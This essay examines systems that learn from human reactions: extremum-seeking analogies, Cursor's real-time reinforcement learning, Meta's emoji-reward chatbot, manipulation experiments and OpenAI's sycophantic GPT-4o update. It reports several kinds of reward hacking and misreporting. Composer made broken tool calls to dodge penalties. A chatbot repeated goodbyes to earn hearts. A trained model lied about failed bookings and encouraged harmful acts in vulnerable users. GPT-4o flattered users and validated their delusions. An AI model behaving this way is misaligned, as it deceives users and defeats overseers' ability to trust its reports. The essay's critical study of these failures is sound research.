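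The experiments show that ordinary people can steer such a search without telling the machine what they want, but not that the machine can find a person's own goal, because the experimenters prescribed the goal and displayed the cost continuously. Isa and colleagues call this a key limitation. They also screened out anyone who failed an attention check five times, which removed some of the people least likely to optimise as the theory assumes. The cost was also an easy one, since the person's best action was the same for any fixed action by the machine.

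### The helper's probe compared with a dither

An extremum seeker perturbs a setting and measures performance, whereas the helper perturbs its response rule and measures where the person ends up. Because the person does the optimising, the helper never estimates the slope of the objective and so needs no demodulation.

At the optimum, a constant dither keeps reducing performance, whereas the helper can keep changing its rule without reducing performance, because every new rule still allows the best pair of actions. With the helper, losses at the optimum come only from variability in the person's own actions.

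Unlike an engine controller, the helper depends on the other agent being good at minimising the cost that matters. If an exoskeleton's wearer moves to avoid discomfort instead of effort, the search will converge on the most comfortable setting, and none of the helper's measurements will reveal the difference.

A machine can use almost the same probe on a person. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), a machine had its own cost function, which was neither the same as the person's nor directly opposed to it. The machine responded to the person's action with a linear rule. It tried two slightly different slopes for the rule, compared its own cost under each, and adjusted the slope toward the one with the lower cost. This is closer to extremum seeking than adaptive play is, because the machine measures its own performance.

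Over repeated trials with 20 people, the machine steered the outcome to its own optimum, which left the participants worse off. They could not see the machine's actions, but they still responded about as well as they could to the cost on their screens. A person's best response is therefore not evidence that a machine is helping. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that such algorithms may need limits when a machine's goals conflict with people's.

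### People adapt and test the machine in return

In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine used pairs of trials to model how each person responded. The participants changed their behaviour as the machine changed its rule, and the outcome shifted in their favour. In theory, each side could keep modelling the other's modelling without end, though the researchers did not observe this.

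A machine's influence also weakens as people adapt to it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports online and in-person studies in which existing methods influenced people correctly for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that robots kept their influence longer if they made their actions harder to anticipate. This could be dangerous on a road, because other drivers avoid collisions partly by predicting what a car will do. It would also undermine adaptive play, which works only if the person can learn the helper's current rule.

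Drivers could also learn to exploit the probing car. At the intersection, the car gave way to people who seemed distracted, so an attentive driver who noticed this could go first by ignoring the car's nudge. Suppose attentive drivers now slow down for a gentle nudge only 40% of the time instead of 80%. When a driver keeps going, a car with the old model raises the probability of distraction from 50% to 80%, although the correct figure is 57%. This error makes the car more cautious, but the nudge is now a much less informative test, and the car rewards drivers who ignore it.

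The probe may also change φ, the state the car is trying to measure. Sadigh and colleagues assume φ stays fixed during the interaction, but acknowledge that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. The belief update would then combine reactions from before and after the change as if φ had stayed the same.

The problem is harder when the unknown is a preference. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that people are often still learning what they want while someone observes them. An exoskeleton's wearer may come to like strong assistance only after weeks of receiving it. If the search then settles there, the wearer has no better option nearby, but that doesn't show that the helper found what the wearer wanted at the start, because its own actions may have helped create the preference.

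### Who agreed to the test

Unlike the wearer of an exoskeleton, a driver in the next lane cannot agree to the testing or withdraw from it. That driver may not know about the test, may have to brake because of it, and shares the collision risk with the people in any car behind. Most of the benefit goes to the passengers of the probing car. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept such actions, and warn that people might not always react well to them.

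Telling drivers in advance would make the test fairer but could make it less accurate, since people who know how the car interprets their reactions can change how they react. Adaptive play has less of this conflict. A person who understands the helper's rule can respond to it sooner and better, so the helper has no reason to hide what it is doing as long as the two share a goal.

### Asking instead of acting

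An agent can also learn what people want by asking them to judge behaviour that has not happened. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes one such method, DeepMind's ReQueST. The designers first train a model of how the environment works, using random behaviour or safe demonstrations by experts. The system uses this model to generate imaginary sequences of actions, a person rates each step, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings. The agent starts work only when the person is satisfied with those predictions.

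The system generates four kinds of sequence:

- ones on which several copies of the reward network disagree, because a rating there is most informative;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which expose cases where the network wrongly rates bad behaviour as good;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which show the person possible disasters;
- ones unlike any the person has seen before.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area while avoiding a trap. It trained from the corner far from the trap and was then tested from the corner next to it. Agents that learned from their real movements reached the goal quickly in training and never learned about the trap. ReQueST included the trap in its imaginary sequences, and with enough ratings its agent stopped crashing. In a car-racing game, its agent scored much higher than those trained with the older methods. Simulated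 users supplied the ratings in both tests.

The method avoids the central danger of probing, because the agent can learn that a state is unacceptable without entering it. The person also knows about the questions and can decline to answer. But a version of the amplitude problem remains. Leike and Reddy found a trade-off between realistic questions and informative ones. A strange scenario may reveal more about a person's values but may also be impossible. The best balance varied from task to task.

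Asking a person to rate imagined outcomes cannot replace every probe. The ratings cover how good or bad an outcome would be, but the predictions of what will happen come from the model of the environment. Designers who train that model on random behaviour have already taken some of the risks of exploration. If they use only safe demonstrations, the model may be wrong about the dangerous situations that the person most needs to judge. For a car, the model would have to include other drivers' reactions, which Sadigh and colleagues' car learns by probing. Ratings of imaginary traffic cannot show whether the driver in the next lane is looking at a phone.

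People's answers are also imperfect evidence of what they want. Projects that trained language models on human ratings between 2020 and 2022 found that annotators and researchers disagreed in 23% to 37% of cases, yet treated all the ratings as if one person had given them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add that an AI system can fool the people who rate it. They propose instead an assistant that works alongside a person without seeing the goal and learns from the person's corrections. Such an assistant has to act before it knows what the person wants, so it suits only work in which the person can notice and undo its early mistakes.

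## A coding model trained on its users' reactions

Programming suits an assistant that learns from corrections, because programmers usually review changes to their code and can undo most of them. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, described how it trains its own coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. It releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into a reward, and can ship an improved version every five hours. It calls this *real-time RL* (reinforcement learning).

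SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The company renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### The five-hour loop

Developers usually train coding models in simulations that imitate a programmer's computer and give the model a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) points out that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Models may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect a fake environment and try tricks there to earn more reward.

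Training on real use avoids both problems. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version and converts the reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
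4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The cycle has to be fast so that the reactions come from nearly the same version that Cursor is training. Reactions to an old version show how to improve that version, but the same change may not help the current one. Similarly, an extremum seeker needs measurements that reflect its current setting.

### Random outputs as a dither

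Cursor had already used this approach for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the learning rule, a *policy gradient* method. The model's actions vary at random, and training makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely.

The similarity to extremum seeking is easiest to see with one setting. Suppose a policy tries u + σz, where u is the current setting, z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the variation. The policy gradient multiplies the reward g by z/σ. For small σ, averaging this product works as it did for a sine-wave dither and leaves

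mean of g(u + σz) · z/σ ≈ g′(u).

The random variation corresponds to the dither, and multiplying the reward by z/σ corresponds to demodulation. Cursor's posts don't mention extremum seeking, so the comparison is an inference.

Tab's choice is whether to show a suggestion. In a simplified example from the post, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of

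0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Suppose the model shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability q. If users would accept 40% of these suggestions, the average reward rises with q at a rate of 0.15, so training increases q. If they would accept only 10%, the rate is −0.15 and training reduces q. As q approaches zero, users see fewer of these suggestions and the estimate of the rate becomes noisier. Once the model stops showing them, training can't detect whether users' preferences have changed and they would now accept them. An extremum seeker has the same problem when the optimum moves after its dither has died out.

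### Where the comparison fails

An extremum seeker can give each of six magnets its own dither frequency, but not each of the billions of weights in a language model. The policy gradient method instead varies the model's outputs and calculates exactly how each weight affects their probabilities, so only the users' reactions have to be measured by experiment. This makes training feasible, but Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data.

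The best settings also keep changing, because programmers start new projects and adapt to each version of the model. The 2005 convergence theorem requires the plant to settle before the controller adjusts, which may not happen here. Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour and can update the model in five hours, but badly structured code may take months to slow a project down. As with the bioreactor's fast dither, a coding model could earn rewards for code that works today and causes trouble later.

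An engine's torque is a close measure of what the designer wants, whereas Cursor has to infer the usefulness of code from clues such as whether the user keeps it. The policy gradient theorem shows how to estimate the slope of the average reward, but no theorem guarantees that the search converges or stays safe. Cursor relies on regression tests to protect against a bad version, and these can catch only the kinds of failure they cover. The post gives no limit on how far one version's behaviour may depart from the last.

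### What Cursor's figures measure

Cursor ran an *A/B test* of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and it published them without sample sizes or margins of error.

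If users normally keep 80% of edits, fewer than 10,000 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect a 2.28% increase. Cursor has far more data than that, so chance is probably not the main concern. It is harder to tell what the increase means. A programmer may keep an edit because it is good or because they did not read it carefully. None of the three figures measures whether the code is correct, secure or easy to maintain.

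Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. They benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore. If users had previously accepted 30% of suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so this could spare programmers many interruptions, but the figures don't show whether the accepted code was right or whether anyone finished their work sooner.

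### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

The learning rule can produce these broken calls without the model planning them, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time, a valid call earns −0.6 on average. Training then makes valid calls less likely on such tasks and other outputs more likely, including broken calls. Training didn't discourage them because Cursor discarded those examples. On easy tasks, valid calls earn a positive reward and remain common. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

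Cursor used a more precise correction for a later version. *Composer 2.5* explains that one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so the company inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. For that step only, it then trains the model towards the output the model produces when given the hint.

In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. With rewards of 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question, asking scores better on average than any edit with less than a 50% chance of success, however clear the request. Without a fix, the number of edits would have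 fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Both failures are examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what its designers intended. Jackson and colleagues concede that real-time RL increases this risk, because the model may exploit any gap in how they collect data or calculate rewards. But they argue that hacking is also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score, but real users trying to get their work done will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

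This argument is sound for faults that users notice and that their reactions reveal. A program that crashes at once will usually draw a complaint. But Cursor discovered Composer's excessive questions by monitoring how often it edited code, while the reward was encouraging the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet because users can't react to a fault they haven't found.

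Such faults are common in code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Further analysis suggested that these problems later slowed the projects down.

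The projects adopted Cursor before real-time RL for Composer, and users could choose models from several companies, so the study does not show what Cursor's training method does to code. Newer models may also write better code. But the study does show that a project can accumulate problems over months while its programmers keep accepting changes. Suppose one version's edits survive 90% of the time and 5% contain a hidden security flaw, while another's survive 92% of the time and 10% contain one. A reward based on survival favours the second version, and much of the harm falls on the people who later use the software.

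Meta's chatbot provides a more direct test, because real users rewarded a hack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji. Users give one to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this prediction, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. They tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

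| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Hearts increased, so users' reactions did not reveal the problem, and the researchers found it by reading the replies. As with the lost-beam penalty at Los Alamos, the outcome depended on a weight that the researchers had to find by trial. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

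### Manipulation learned from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a different group from the accelerator researchers, looked for more serious harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval or disapproval of simulated users. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation: therapy, travel booking, advice about risky actions, and politics.

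In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had already been safety-trained.

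The harm also occurred in another version of the therapy test, where only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Average approval would not reveal this. If harmful replies raised approval among those 2% from 40% to 90%, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, and the new version would look like an improvement in an A/B test.

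The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little for the therapy model, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about successful bookings in the booking test, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, they showed no difference from the original model.

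These experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but they don't measure how often commercial products behave this way. No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, gave similar results, but all of them are far weaker than current systems. A coding assistant could do something comparable by claiming to have run tests when it hadn't, mainly to users who never check. Cursor's published account reports no such behaviour.

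### Gaining by changing the users

A system can also raise its score by making its users easier to please. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a news service whose software is scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. The software can improve its predictions, but it can also make its readership more predictable by changing readers' interests or driving some readers away. Changing the readership in this way is an example of what they call *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which a system alters the distribution of its own inputs.

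They built a very simple test of whether a learner will exploit this. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest average error at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. That prediction increases the average squared error by at least 0.25 now but reduces error later.

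An ordinary learner, which minimized only its current error, almost always made the honest prediction. Population-based training changed that result. It runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, so learners that did well because they happened to make future predictions easier were copied. The score was the same under both methods, but selection rewarded effects that each learner's own updates ignored.

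In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy faster but changed readers' interests more and faster. The simulation assumed that reading an article increases interest in its topic, so some change was inevitable, and the experiment tested only whether the training method would increase it. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

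Applying this to Cursor is an inference, but a company that selects versions by A/B testing resembles the process that copies the best learners. If one version's confident explanations lead programmers to review less carefully, they will keep more of its edits during a long test, and the company will select it partly because it made its users less careful reviewers. Cursor could test for this by planting known errors in code and measuring whether users of one version find fewer of them.

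### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

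OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway. It completed the release on 25 April, saw by 27 April that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

This partly supports Cursor's argument, since wide use revealed the fault within days. But users' ratings had probably helped to cause the fault, and their approval in the A/B test had counted in favour of the update. By the time the problem was clear, the update had reached everyone using the model.

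OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help if satisfaction means that people are glad of the advice months later, but it may not if the company measures how often they come back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says one version of the update won its A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

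Later experiments found that people do favour such replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a less agreeable chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic models more. A reward based on their ratings would therefore favour the replies that distorted their judgement.

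*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses online discussions, describes some users who, when they noticed sycophancy, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Later conversational feedback would then lack their objections and come increasingly from people who had not noticed or did not mind.

Sycophancy may have causes other than user ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found sycophancy in models before any training on human feedback, although another researcher could not reproduce the result on OpenAI's models. Removing the thumbs-up reward might therefore not remove the behaviour.

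### Longer tasks and smaller groups

Other researchers are trying to learn more from each reaction. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that trains a personal assistant during use, from repeated questions and corrections as well as explicit ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the follow-up messages in recorded conversations and reports better results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following. A correction contains more information than a thumbs-down because it can explain what was wrong, but the user still has to notice the error.

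Cursor expects its model to work for hours between user reactions as tasks become longer. Jackson and colleagues think these reactions will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of one edit. They could also reveal problems that take a few hours to appear. But if each reaction were as noisy as before, having a quarter as many would double the random error in the estimated slope. Each probe would also be larger, since the model could make many changes, some of them irreversible, before anyone looked.

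The company is also exploring versions for particular organisations. These could learn a team's conventions, but they would also learn from a smaller group with shared blind spots. If a team rarely checks for security flaws, its reactions do little to train the model to avoid them.
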